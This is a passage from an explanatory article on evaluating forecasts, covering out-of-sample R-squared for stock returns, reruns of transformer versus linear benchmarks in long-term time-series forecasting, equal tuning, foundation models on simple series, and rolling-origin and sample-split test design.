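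The same formula is a reason to distrust high R-squared values. Campbell and Thompson warn that regressions with a large R-squared "would be too profitable to believe". *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* combines forecasts from 13 predictors and reports monthly R-squared values of up to 5.41% for 1996–2019. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.108, an R-squared of 5.41% would multiply the average return by almost six. The paper also reports that the gains shrank when it extended the data to 2024.

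### Why the sign is unreliable for stock returns

Even if a true monthly R-squared of 0.43% is valuable, it is almost impossible to confirm. A forecaster who knew the exact relationship and had nothing to estimate would still need about $16/R^2$ months, which is 3,700 months or more than 300 years, before the average advantage over the mean reached two standard errors. In an earlier version of their paper, Campbell and Thompson show that a variable with a real and stable relationship to returns is quite likely to forecast poorly for a long time.

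In practice the forecaster must also estimate the relationship, which lowers the expected score. Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, derive a rule of thumb that, for regressions with one predictor, the expected out-of-sample R-squared is the true R-squared minus 1/N, where N is the number of months used for estimation. With 500 months, the true R-squared must exceed 0.20% for the expected out-of-sample R-squared to be positive. They estimate a true R-squared of only 0.14% for a typical predictor, so its expected out-of-sample R-squared is −0.06% even though it contains some information.

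Slightly more than half of the 46 published predictors that Guo and Wachter study have a negative R-squared. They then test the same predictors without forecasting the size of the return. They buy or short the market depending on whether the predictor is above or below its past average, choosing the direction that has made money so far. On average, these portfolios earned significantly more than their exposure to the market would explain. The extra return became insignificant after publication, so this is better evidence that the predictors worked in the past than that they still work.

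The choice between zero and the historical mean as the baseline can also change the sign. If returns are independent with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{zero: } \sigma^2 + \mu^2, \qquad \text{average of } T \text{ past months: } \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

Zero is a harder baseline to beat than the historical mean when $\mu^2/\sigma^2$ is below $1/T$. For the whole market, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108, this holds for histories shorter than about seven years. Single stocks are much noisier. If a stock's average monthly return above Treasury bills is 0.8% and its standard deviation is 15%, zero is the harder baseline until the history reaches 29 years. With five years of data, a forecast of zero would have an R-squared of about 1.4% against the stock's own historical mean. A model that always forecasts zero could therefore appear to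 have more than three times the predictive power of Campbell and Thompson's earnings ratio.

### R-squared and the direction of the market

Some forecasters report that a model predicts whether the market will rise or fall more often than chance, although its R-squared is near or below zero. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, shows that the two results are compatible. The baseline is a return of zero. Suppose the forecast has the right sign with probability $p$, and that this probability doesn't depend on the size of the move. The forecast with the lowest squared error then predicts only a fraction $2p-1$ of the usual size of a move, because most of its correct calls cancel against wrong ones. Its R-squared is

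$$R^2 = \kappa\,(2p-1)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the distribution of returns. It would be about 0.64 for normally distributed returns. Zhang estimates 0.55 for daily returns of the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones index.

With the S&P 500 value, a model that predicts the direction correctly 55% of the time can have an R-squared of at most 0.0055 under these assumptions, and one that is correct 60% of the time can reach 0.022. Even a model that always predicts the direction correctly, but estimates the size of each move from recent volatility alone, has an R-squared of only 0.55.

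These values assume that the model makes suitably small forecasts. If it forecasts a move of the usual size every day, the other assumptions give an R-squared of $\kappa(4p-3)$. That is −0.44 for a model that is right 55% of the time, and it is positive only above 75%. Zhang's simulations, which combine real returns with artificial forecasts of their direction, show this pattern. They also produce some negative scores for forecasts of the ideal size, because a model can by chance be right mostly on quiet days.

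A negative R-squared therefore doesn't rule out skill at predicting direction. But directional accuracy needs a baseline too. The market rises on more days than it falls, so a model that always forecasts a rise is right more than half the time.

### Predictors shuffled in time

Shuffling can help show whether a near-zero score hides some information. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, used it on a model from Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, who had argued that more complex models forecast returns better. The model turns 15 predictors into 12,000 random nonlinear combinations and fits a ridge regression to only the last 12 months of data. Guo and colleagues added an intercept, which the original left out, and chose the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation.

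From 1931 to 2020, this model's R-squared was −0.01 against the average return of the same 12 months. In almost half the months, cross-validation chose the strongest shrinkage available, which reduces the model to that average. The 12-month average is a noisy baseline. If monthly returns were independent, a forecast of zero would have a squared error about 6% lower than the average's, so even an R-squared slightly above zero would have been weak evidence of skill.

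Guo and colleagues then replaced the predictors for each forecast with a block from a randomly chosen period and left the returns as they were. This kept the predictors' own patterns over time but removed any link with the returns that followed. They did this 100 times, refitting the model each time. An investment strategy based on the real predictors had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, the same as the average across the shuffled runs. The R-squared with the real predictors was slightly lower than in any shuffled run.

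This is good evidence that the model learned nothing useful from the timing of the predictors. It is weaker evidence about the predictors themselves, since a year of data is very little to learn from. Training on ten years gave a better result, but it was still within the normal range for shuffled predictors. Guo and Wachter found some information in a larger set of predictors, using simpler portfolios and all the past data.

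### Hundreds of life outcomes

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used a design that avoids most of the problems above. Their data come from a long-running survey of children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. They used answers collected from birth to age nine to try to predict 484 outcomes for the children and their families at age 15, including school suspensions, household income and health.

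For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models, selected the best one by cross-validation, and scored it on families not used in training or selection. They used 2,121 families for this and kept the other half of the data for a final check after peer review. They state that their R-squared uses the training mean as its reference, and they pool the errors from all five folds before dividing. A result like the −8.077 in the ticket experiment is very unlikely here, because a typical fold has about 400 families and the formula doesn't use the test mean.

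The median R-squared was 0.03, and 31% of the outcomes scored zero or below. An R-squared of 0.03 means the typical error was only 1.5% smaller than the error from predicting the same value for every family. Investors can profit from an even smaller improvement by using it repeatedly, but a 1.5% reduction in error is little help to an agency deciding about one child.

Some outcomes were much more predictable. The highest score was 0.63, for whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent, and several measures of height and weight scored above 0.5. Cantrell and colleagues therefore also compared each selected model with a regression on a single predictor that their software chose automatically. The selected models' median gain in R-squared was only 0.01, and for 31% of outcomes the simple regression did better.

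Height at 15 was only an apparent exception, because the complex model's whole advantage came from a weak baseline. The selected model had an R-squared of 0.62 and the simple regression 0.33, so the model's squared error was 43% lower. But the simple regression used only the child's sex. When the researchers added height at age nine, the regression's R-squared also reached 0.62.

A near-zero score here means that these methods could not predict the outcome six years ahead from this survey and this many families, not that the outcome is unpredictable in principle. Outcomes that combine several survey questions had a median R-squared of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest, which suggests that noise in single answers explains part of the low scores. Outcomes reported by interviewers had a median of −0.03, but the survey covered at most 500 families for these, so estimation error probably lowered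 the scores. Newer methods might also do better, such as models pretrained on many tables of data, which Cantrell and colleagues left out.

However, all the families belong to the same cohort, and predictions could be worse for children born later if the relationships have changed. The study also compared its models with the best entries in an earlier competition, in which hundreds of researchers predicted six outcomes from the same survey. The scores were similar, so poor modeling is unlikely to explain the low values.

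### Finding the cause of a negative value

A few cheap checks can usually separate the main causes of a negative R-squared. In this table, R-squared is the test-mean version:

| Cause | Check | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Biased forecasts | Subtract the average error from every forecast | R-squared rises sharply, while the training mean scores close to zero |
| Shift of level | Score the training mean on the test data | The training mean is also far below zero |
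| Overfitting | Compare training and test errors, then refit with fewer predictors or more shrinkage | Test errors are much larger, and the simpler model scores higher |
| Forecasts that vary too much | Shrink the forecasts towards their average | R-squared rises above zero |
| Tiny test set | Pool the errors, or use fewer and larger folds | The score changes a lot although the model hardly does |
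| No signal | Shuffle the predictors in time and refit | The score is about the same as with the real predictors |

Several causes can occur together, as in fold 9 of the ticket experiment, where the test set was tiny and its average was far from the training mean. Removing the average error requires the test data, so a researcher can use the corrected score to find the problem but shouldn't report it as the model's accuracy. Shuffling can't distinguish a predictor with no information from one whose effect is too weak to estimate with the available data.

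## Published comparisons rerun with stronger baselines

A researcher can check a published gain by repeating the comparison with a baseline the original paper left out. The best-known example concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. From 2019 to 2022, several papers adapted them to long-term forecasting, usually 96 to 720 steps ahead, and reported large improvements over older methods.

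Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, objected that these comparisons between recent transformers and older methods were unfair. The transformers were direct models, which predict all the steps at once. Every other method in those papers was iterated, meaning that it predicted the next step, treated its own forecast as data, and repeated, so its errors built up over a long horizon. The baselines therefore differed from the transformers in forecasting strategy as well as architecture, and either difference could explain the gain.

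### A one-layer linear model

Zeng and colleagues built about the simplest direct model possible. If $x$ holds the last $L$ values of a series and $\hat{y}$ the next $T$ forecasts, the model is

$$\hat{y} = Wx,$$

where $W$ is a $T \times L$ matrix of weights. Each step ahead has its own weighted sum of the past values. All series in a dataset share the same weights, and the model looks only at the series it is forecasting. There are also two variants. DLinear splits the inputs into a moving average and a remainder and gives each its own weights. NLinear subtracts the last value from all the inputs and adds it back to the forecasts.

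They compared these models with five transformer models on nine datasets, including four sets of readings from power-grid transformers (ETT). The table gives the MSE at the shortest horizon, which is 24 weeks for the flu data and 96 steps for the rest.

| Dataset | Best linear model | Best transformer | Cut in MSE | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates (daily) | 0.081 | 0.148 | 45% | 0.081 |
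| Electricity use (hourly) | 0.140 | 0.193 | 27% | 1.588 |
| Road traffic (hourly) | 0.410 | 0.587 | 30% | 2.723 |
| Weather (every 10 minutes) | 0.176 | 0.217 | 19% | 0.259 |
| Flu-like illness (weekly) | 1.683 | 3.228 | 48% | 6.587 |
| ETTh1 (hourly) | 0.374 | 0.376 | Under 1% | 1.295 |
| ETTh2 (hourly) | 0.277 | 0.346 | 20% | 0.432 |
| ETTm1 (every 15 minutes) | 0.299 | 0.379 | 21% | 1.214 |
| ETTm2 (every 15 minutes) | 0.167 | 0.203 | 18% | 0.266 |

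Each dataset has four horizons, which makes 36 comparisons. The best linear model won all of them, and in 21 it reduced MSE by between 20% and 50%. Picking the best of three variants on the test data slightly favors the linear models, but the plain version alone beat FEDformer, the strongest transformer, in 33 of 36.

These results show that the published scores could be reached without a transformer. They don't show how much of the earlier gains came from direct forecasting, because Zeng and colleagues didn't run an iterated version of their linear model. Direct forecasting isn't always better, either. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) trained a network called TimeBridge to output different numbers of steps. On one dataset, forecasting 720 steps in blocks of 336 gave an MSE of 0.464, compared with 0.485 for forecasting all 720 at once.

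### Exchange rates and the naive forecast

DLinear's 45% gain on exchange rates at 96 days looks less impressive next to the naive forecast, which had the same MSE of 0.081. The two also tied at 336 days, with an MSE of 0.305. DLinear was clearly better only at 720 days, with 0.643 against 0.823. The naive forecast's MSE roughly doubled, from 0.081 to 0.167, when the horizon doubled from 96 to 192 days, as it would on a random walk.

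Another experiment suggests why the transformers did so badly here. When Zeng and colleagues shuffled the input values for exchange rates, the linear model's MSE rose by 27% on average, but the errors of the three transformers they tested hardly changed. Only the last value helps to forecast a random walk, and a model that doesn't react to the order of its inputs can't be picking that value out.

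Forecasting the average of the 96 inputs ignores their order. On an exact random walk with steps of variance $\sigma^2$, the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, has an expected squared error that averages $48.5\sigma^2$ over the next 96 steps. The difference between the last value and the input average has variance $31.5\sigma^2$, so forecasting the average raises the expected error to $80\sigma^2$, or 65% more. FEDformer's MSE was 83% above the naive forecast's.

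The naive forecast also did well on the weather data, although Zeng and colleagues don't discuss this result. Its MAE was lower than that of all five transformers at every horizon. At 96 steps its MAE was 0.254, compared with 0.296 for FEDformer, although FEDformer had the lower MSE. The electricity and traffic data have strong daily patterns, so they needed a seasonal naive forecast as a baseline, but the paper doesn't include one.

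### The missing mean predictor

The mean predictor is missing too, but the way researchers scale these datasets gives a rough idea of its score. They subtract each series' training mean and divide by its training standard deviation. Predicting the training mean then means predicting zero, and the MSE of that forecast is the average squared value of the scaled test data. If the test data have the same mean and variance as the training data, that MSE is 1, and any model's R-squared relative to the training mean is one minus its MSE. On the electricity dataset, the linear model's R-squared would then be about 0.86 and the naive forecast's about −0.59.

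This is an inference, because the paper reports neither the mean predictor's score nor the variance of the test data. The naive forecast's score allows a partial check. For a stationary series with variance $V$, its expected squared error $h$ steps ahead is $2(1-\rho_h)V$, where $\rho_h$ is the correlation between values $h$ steps apart. On electricity, the naive forecast's squared error averages 1.588 over 96 hours. This makes $V$ 0.79 if the correlations average zero over those four days, as they would for a purely daily pattern, and 0.99 if they average 0.2. Unless the level of demand shifted, the training mean therefore probably scores between 0.8 and 1, well below the naive forecast's error but far above the linear model's.

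On the flu data, the training mean can't score near 1. For any two numbers, $(a-b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$. If $a$ is the last value and $b$ is the outcome, the naive forecast's MSE can't be much more than four times the training mean's. The naive forecast scored 7.13 at 36 weeks, so the training mean must score at least about 1.8. NLinear scored 1.70, but the paper doesn't show whether that is far better than the training mean or hardly better.

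### Unequal inputs

Zeng and colleagues' comparison was also mismatched. The linear models received the last 336 values as input and the transformers only 96, and most of the transformers' scores were taken from the FEDformer paper instead of new runs. Zeng and colleagues explain that linear models underfit when the input is short, while the transformers of the time mostly got no better, and sometimes got worse, with longer inputs. Giving each model the input length that suits it is defensible, but the linear models still had more past data to forecast from.

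Another experiment in the same paper makes an equal comparison possible, because it includes a linear model that reads 96 values:

| Dataset and horizon | Linear, 336 inputs | Linear, 96 inputs | FEDformer, 96 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, 96 steps | 0.082 | 0.084 | 0.148 |
| Exchange rates, 720 steps | 0.964 | 0.763 | 1.195 |
| ETTh1, 96 steps | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.376 |
| ETTh1, 720 steps | 0.624 | 0.515 | 0.506 |

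With equal inputs, the linear model was still much more accurate on exchange rates, but FEDformer's MSE was 2% to 6% lower at all four horizons on ETTh1.

Later papers introduced the opposite mismatch by giving every model 96 past values as input. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that most methods are compared at this length. DLinear's designers had said that it was too short for their model. On the weather data, DLinear's MSE at 96 steps was about 0.196 in papers that used this rule and 0.176 in papers that tuned its settings. Unequal inputs also persist in *TimeBraid* (2026), which compares a foundation model that reads 2,880 past values with baselines that keep their official input lengths, most of which are much shorter.

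### Better transformers and equivalent linear models

One reply to Zeng and colleagues was that the older transformers had trained too briefly. *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) notes that Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer had made fewer than ten passes through the training data, and trains them for much longer on the same nine datasets.

Other researchers later designed better transformers. PatchTST cuts the input into short segments and, like the linear models, forecasts each series separately with shared weights. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) compared PatchTST with DLinear, giving both the same inputs and tuning both. PatchTST's MSE was 11% to 20% lower than DLinear's on all four datasets. Zeng and colleagues' result therefore applies to the transformers available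 in 2022.

Linear models also multiplied, each with its own claimed advantage. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that many of them are nearly or exactly the same model. The proof for DLinear is short. Let $D$ be the matrix that turns the inputs into their moving average, and let $B$ and $C$ be the weights for the remainder and the moving average. Leaving out the constant terms, the forecast is

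$$B(x - Dx) + C\,Dx = (B - BD + CD)\,x .$$

This is a single matrix multiplied by $x$, so every DLinear model is an ordinary linear regression. Setting $B = C = A$ gives $Ax$, so DLinear can also reproduce any linear regression. FITS, which works with the frequencies in a series, is also equivalent to linear regression if it filters out none of them and the input is about as long as the horizon or longer.

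NLinear's only restriction is that the weights for each forecast step must add up to 1. If every input rises by 10, so does every forecast, which helps when the level of a series shifts. Another group of models scales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation. Their weights must also add up to 1, and their constant term grows with the window's standard deviation. That leaves three slightly different kinds of linear model.

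Equivalent models can score very differently. In Zeng and colleagues' table, the plain linear model has an MSE of 0.964 for exchange rates 720 days ahead, while DLinear has 0.643, a third less. Both can represent exactly the same forecasts, so the gap must come from how training proceeded and when it stopped. An exact formula gives the weights that minimize squared error on the training data, so gradual training isn't necessary. Toner and Darlow found that the formula gave better forecasts than the trained models in 72% of test settings.

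Researchers still find restricted linear regressions among newer models. In *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) reviewed about 35 small forecasting models and showed that the smallest are linear maps that drop some frequencies or fold the series by its period. They also checked 16 official code repositories and found discrepancies of up to 289 times in reported model sizes.

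### Equal tuning

Newer models might still outperform PatchTST or DLinear if all were tuned equally. In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks to find good settings. They found that slight changes to the setup or the error measure changed which model came first.

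Their preprint, *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), covers five of the models and more than 3,500 trained networks. Each model got 40 tuning trials on each dataset. Three different models ranked first, depending on which forecast horizon was left out. Tuning lowered DLinear's MSE on the weather data from 0.198 to 0.168, a 15% reduction that is larger than many published gains over DLinear.

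Brigato and colleagues also built a new model, iPatch, by combining PatchTST with iTransformer, a transformer that relates the different series to one another. They then showed how easily they could have declared it the winner:

| Model | Average MSE over 14 datasets | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| iPatch | 0.604 | 3.07 |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 3.43 |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 3.50 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 3.57 |
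| iTransformer | 0.570 | 3.71 |
| DLinear | 0.797 | 3.71 |

iPatch has the best average rank and iTransformer ties for the worst, but iTransformer has the lowest average MSE. TimeMixer's average MSE of 2,408 must come from an enormous error on at least one dataset, since its average rank is ordinary. DLinear beat each of the other models on six or seven of the 14 datasets, but its higher average MSE means it tended to lose by more than it won.

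A Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would produce, gave a p-value of 0.95, so the ranks give no evidence that any of the six models is better than the others. But with six models and 14 datasets, a standard follow-up test would detect a difference between two models only if their average ranks were about two places apart.

The preprint reports one significant difference among the 15 pairs of models. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets (p = 0.05). But if all six models were equally good, about one of the 15 pairs would show a split this uneven by chance. The evidence is somewhat stronger than this calculation suggests, because iPatch is a modification of iTransformer and that pair was the obvious one to test.

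### Inputs and parameters that matter more than architecture

Moretti and colleagues argue that fair tuning isn't enough, because models also differ in ways that papers treat as implementation details. One such detail is whether a model uses the same parameters for every series (global) or also learns some that are specific to each series (hybrid). TimeMixer's code includes per-series parameters, while iTransformer's doesn't. Moretti and colleagues ran both models both ways on hourly electricity use, forecasting 96 steps ahead:

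| Per-series parameters | iTransformer's MSE | TimeMixer's MSE | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in TimeMixer, as in the original code | 0.154 | 0.151 | TimeMixer, by 2% |
| In neither | 0.154 | 0.180 | iTransformer, by 14% |
| In both | 0.139 | 0.151 | iTransformer, by 8% |

A reader of the first row would credit TimeMixer's architecture with a small gain, although iTransformer is better in both of the equal comparisons.

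Per-series parameters lowered the MSE of all four models in the experiment by 6% to 14% on the weather data, where the series measure different things, such as temperature and humidity. But on road traffic, where all the sensors measure the same thing, they raised the MSE of three of the four models by about 6%.

Calendar inputs, such as the hour of the day, cause a similar problem. The original iTransformer uses them, but the original PatchTST doesn't. On solar power, iTransformer's MSE of 0.197 is 12% lower than PatchTST's 0.225. When PatchTST also gets calendar inputs, its MSE falls to 0.196, about the same as iTransformer's.

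Moretti and colleagues then compared architectures, giving each the same calendar inputs and tuning. On the weather data, seven neural networks of very different designs had MSEs between 0.147 and 0.149. Fitting a separate linear regression to each weather variable gave the lowest MSE, 0.144, although several of the networks had a lower MAE. On this dataset, the choice between a global and a hybrid model mattered more than the choice of network. On the traffic data, architecture still mattered, and MSEs ranged from 0.345 for PatchTST to 0.390 for a recurrent network.

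They also replaced iTransformer's attention layer, which relates the series to one another and gives the model its name, with a simple feedforward layer. The MSE stayed within 1% of the original on three datasets and fell by 7% on solar power, so the attention layer cannot explain the original model's accuracy on these datasets. All of these experiments used three random seeds and a horizon of 96 steps, and the effects could differ in size at longer horizons.

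To make such differences visible, Moretti and colleagues propose a "forecasting model card" that authors would publish with a new model. It asks for:

- the length of the input, the treatment of missing values, and whether the model can forecast series it wasn't trained on
- whether the model is global, local (separate parameters for every series) or hybrid, and which parameters the series share
- the scaling of the data and any calendar or other additional inputs
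- the components that process each series over time, and their computing cost
- the components that relate the series to one another, if there are any, and their computing cost

The card would have shown the problems with TimeMixer and PatchTST, and the difference between 336 and 96 inputs. But it has no field for the number of tuning trials, the training loss, or whether the forecasts are direct or iterated. Zeng and colleagues started from the mismatch between direct and iterated forecasts.

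### Foundation models on elementary series

*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) found that a tuned autoregression, which forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, was competitive on seven datasets with the best time series foundation models then available. Foundation models have since improved and now do well on large shared benchmarks.

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three forecasting models on series so simple that the best forecast is known. The test used 1,024 series from each of 28 processes, such as straight lines, waves, pure noise and random walks. The models were given 208 values and forecast the next 48 without any training on these processes. The baselines were the naive forecast and the mean of the past values.

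Chronos-2, the strongest of the three models, passed many of the tests. On straight lines its MAE was about 1% of the mean predictor's. It also came close to the best possible forecast on unpredictable series, matching the mean predictor on normally distributed noise and scoring an MAE 2% above the naive forecast's on random walks. It had more trouble with two kinds of predictable series:

- On exponential growth, its MAE was 37% of the naive forecast's. That is a large improvement over a flat line, but fitting an exponential curve would leave almost no error.
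- On waves that speed up over time, its MAE was 6% higher than the mean predictor's.

Moirai, another of the models, failed a more basic test. On random walks, its MAE was 1.07 times the naive forecast's when the input contained only the target series. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues added a second, unrelated random walk to the input, the ratio rose to 4.75, while Chronos-2 wasn't affected.

All three models made little use of a leading indicator. In this test, the second series was an exact copy of the target shifted 48 steps ahead, so the input already contained all 48 values to be forecast, and copying them would have given zero error. On random walks, Chronos-2's MAE fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of the naive forecast. Fine-tuning on series of this type lowered the ratio to 0.77. Chronos-2 reproduced the target almost perfectly when the second series had no shift and extended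 into the forecast period. A forecaster who knows the lag can therefore move the leading series to the matching dates before giving it to the model.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues also compared Chronos-2 with DLinear on two real series. One is the hourly flow of the Delaware River, with the flow about 100 miles upstream as an indicator that leads by 14 hours. The other is Nvidia's share price, with the actual price 16 days later as an artificial indicator. The scores are MASE:

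| Series | Chronos-2 alone | Chronos-2 with indicator | DLinear alone | DLinear with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River | 7.16 | 6.74 | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| Nvidia | 10.56 | 9.90 | 11.29 | 4.29 |

DLinear gained much more from the indicators, but the comparison favored it. Its training on each series included many examples of the lag, and the researchers tuned its input length, while Chronos-2 had to infer the lag from the input alone. DLinear's final lead on the river series was less than 1%. Its score of 4.29 on the Nvidia series is poor, since copying the indicator would have scored zero.

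### When the critic chooses the baseline

If a simple model matches a complex one on the same test data, the complexity wasn't needed to reach that score. One such simple model is enough to show this, even if the critic searched hard for it, provided the search didn't use the test data. Showing that the complex model can't do better takes much more evidence, because the critic may have tuned it badly or given it the wrong inputs.

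Researchers who argue for simple models also have an incentive to give their preferred model more attention, because their paper is more striking if that model wins. Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026) searched extensively for the best settings for linear models, including how much of the input to use for scaling and how far the series should share weights. Their linear models beat transformers and other networks on six of eight benchmarks. This is good evidence that well-tuned linear models are strong baselines, but it would be evidence against the networks only if their settings had been searched as thoroughly.

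An equal number of trials can still favor the simpler model. The search in Brigato and colleagues' preprint covered four input lengths, four learning rates, up to four layer counts and up to six network widths. DLinear doesn't use the last two settings, so it has only 16 combinations, and 40 trials are enough to test them all. For a transformer with 384 combinations, 40 trials cover only about a tenth. More trials for the transformers might have widened their lead over DLinear, but would also have taken far more computing time.

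## Single test periods and other choices made by the evaluator

Equal tuning makes a comparison fairer, but the result also depends on the data on which the evaluator tests the models. A short test period can favor one model by luck, and researchers can change the ranking by choosing other dates, series or datasets.

### One test period is a small sample

ETTh1, one of the hourly power-transformer datasets in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, seems to offer plenty of test data. Nixtla, a forecasting software company, documents the usual split, which reserves the last 2,880 of 14,400 hours for testing, with forecast horizons of up to 720 hours. The dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, gives the split as 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing.

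In 2,880 hours of test data, a 720-hour forecast can cover hours 1 to 720, hours 2 to 721, and so on, for a total of 2,161 windows. Each window contains 720 forecasts, so the reported MSE averages more than 1.5 million squared errors for each series. But neighboring windows share 719 of their 720 hours, and only four windows fit without overlapping.

The overlapping windows add very little. If a model's error in a given hour doesn't depend on when it made the forecast, and errors in different hours are independent, then averaging all 2,161 windows estimates the model's true error about as precisely as averaging 3.4 separate windows. This is slightly less precise than averaging the four separate windows, because the overlapping windows give two thirds of the weight to the middle half of the test period.

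In practice, errors in neighboring hours are correlated, which leaves even less information. If the correlation between losses one hour apart is $\phi$, and it fades by the same factor with every further hour, then $n$ losses determine their average about as well as

$$n\,\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}$$

independent ones. With $\phi = 0.98$, the correlation halves about every 34 hours, and the 2,880 hours are worth about 29 independent observations. If the errors depend mainly on something that lasts for weeks, such as unusually cold weather, the right number is closer to four.

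The test period also covers only part of a year. The ETTh1 data begin in July 2016, so the test period runs from about late October 2017 to late February 2018. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model forecasts in summer. The dataset has seven series, but they all describe the same transformer, so one cold spell can affect all of them.

Hewamalage and colleagues raise the same problem for business data, where an evaluation may cover only the Christmas season. They add that a single, fixed origin gives only one forecast for each step ahead on each series. But a fixed origin is simple and lets competition organizers keep the test data secret. It may also be enough when a collection has many series that end at different dates, as in the M3 and M4 competitions, because the test periods then cover many different conditions.

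### Rolling-origin evaluation

A rolling-origin evaluation has five steps:

1. Choose the horizon, the first origin and the distance between origins.
2. Fit the model using only data up to the first origin. This includes scaling the data and choosing settings.
3. Forecast the whole horizon and record the errors.
4. Move the origin forward, give the model the data that have since become available, and forecast again.
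5. Stop at the last origin that still has a full horizon of data after it. Average the errors over the origins, separately for short and long horizons if both matter.

The ETTh1 data continue to July 2018, so the usual split leaves about four months unused. Placing the first forecast origin after 360 days and moving it forward 30 days at a time would give 12 separate 720-hour test windows. They would cover every season, but only one winter.

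Researchers can let the training data grow with each origin (an expanding window) or drop the oldest observations to keep the training set the same size (a fixed-length window). An expanding window suits short series, but its earliest origins have the least training data, which can make the average error too pessimistic. A fixed-length window can help when old data no longer resemble the present, but it makes little difference to methods such as exponential smoothing, which give the distant past almost no weight. Researchers can also let the window grow to a certain length and then keep it there.

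At each new origin, the researcher can refit the model or keep the fitted model and give it the latest values as inputs. Hewamalage and colleagues describe refitting at every origin as normal for exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which take little computation to fit. Researchers tend to retrain machine-learning models less often, for example after the behavior of the series changes.

Rolling origins make it easier for later values to leak into forecasts, because test data from one origin become training data for the next. A researcher who smooths or scales the whole series before splitting it lets later values influence earlier forecasts. A model trained on many series can also leak if their dates don't line up, since it may learn about the COVID-19 pandemic from one series and then appear to forecast it in another. Hassanat and Altarawneh's free forecasting software, described in *EASYRESEARCH*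 (2026), includes an automated test for leaks that changes every value after the origin and confirms that no forecast changes.

Testing a model from rolling origins can't show how accurate it will be after an event unlike anything in the data. If the level of a series shifts for the first time after the evaluation ends, the measured error will be far lower than the error after the shift.

### Choosing the first test date after seeing the results

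Even with rolling origins, the evaluator has to choose where testing begins. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated the effect of trying many starting dates and reporting the most favorable one.

They compare a small regression with a larger one that adds predictors. The researcher refits both before every forecast and scores all forecasts from the first test date to the end of the data. The test statistic is the small model's total squared error minus the large model's, divided by the variance of the errors. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the data before the first test date. If there is one extra predictor, it is useless, and the errors have constant variance, then in large samples the statistic behaves like

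$$\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,(Z_1^2 - Z_2^2) + \ln \lambda,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The first term is luck and averages zero. The second is negative and gives the expected cost of estimating a useless coefficient. After $t$ observations, that cost is about $1/t$ of the error variance per forecast, and adding it up from the first test date to the end gives $-\ln\lambda$. If testing starts halfway through the data, the larger model should lose by about 0.69 error variances in total.

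The formula gives a valid critical value for any date chosen in advance. But if researchers try every date between 10% and 90% of the way through the data and keep the smallest p-value, a test at the 5% level finds a useless predictor significant 15% of the time. With five useless predictors, the rate is nearly 22%. To keep the true rate at 5% with one extra predictor, researchers would have to require a smallest p-value below 1.3%.

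Searching among late starting dates produces the most false positives. Searching only between 80% and 90% of the way through the data already raises the false-positive rate above 10%. This is probably because short test periods overlap less. The last 10% of the data is only half of the last 20%, while the last 80% is most of the last 90%. Each late date therefore adds more of a new chance to find a false positive. Real predictive power is easiest to detect with an early date, which leaves more data to test on.

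Hansen and Timmermann tested predictors of monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010, varying the date at which the test period began. The default spread, which is the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, often looked significant if testing began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it began earlier or later. Its smallest p-value was 0.034, which rose above 0.10 after correcting for the search over start dates. The dividend yield's smallest p-value was below 0.001, and it stayed significant after the correction.

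Kolev and Karapandza (2017) examined 21 predictors of stock returns in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference* and found that the results varied extremely with the starting date of the test period. They recommend graphing the result for every possible starting date and using a test based on the average or the maximum over all dates.

They also doubt that corrections such as Hansen and Timmermann's work well for predictors like the dividend yield, which change very slowly and whose unexpected changes correlate with unexpected returns. In their simulations of a similar predictor, another published correction that was meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 10% to 13% of the time, even with 1,200 months of data. They instead use simulated data that preserve these features, and still reject the hypothesis that none of the 21 predictors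 works.

### Test periods that researchers already know

Machine-learning benchmarks with a standard split prevent researchers from picking a favorable split date. But everyone then tests on the same data, so the best published score is partly luck. Suppose 50 equally good models have measured errors that vary independently around the same true value, with a standard deviation of 2%. The best will look about 4.5% better than average.

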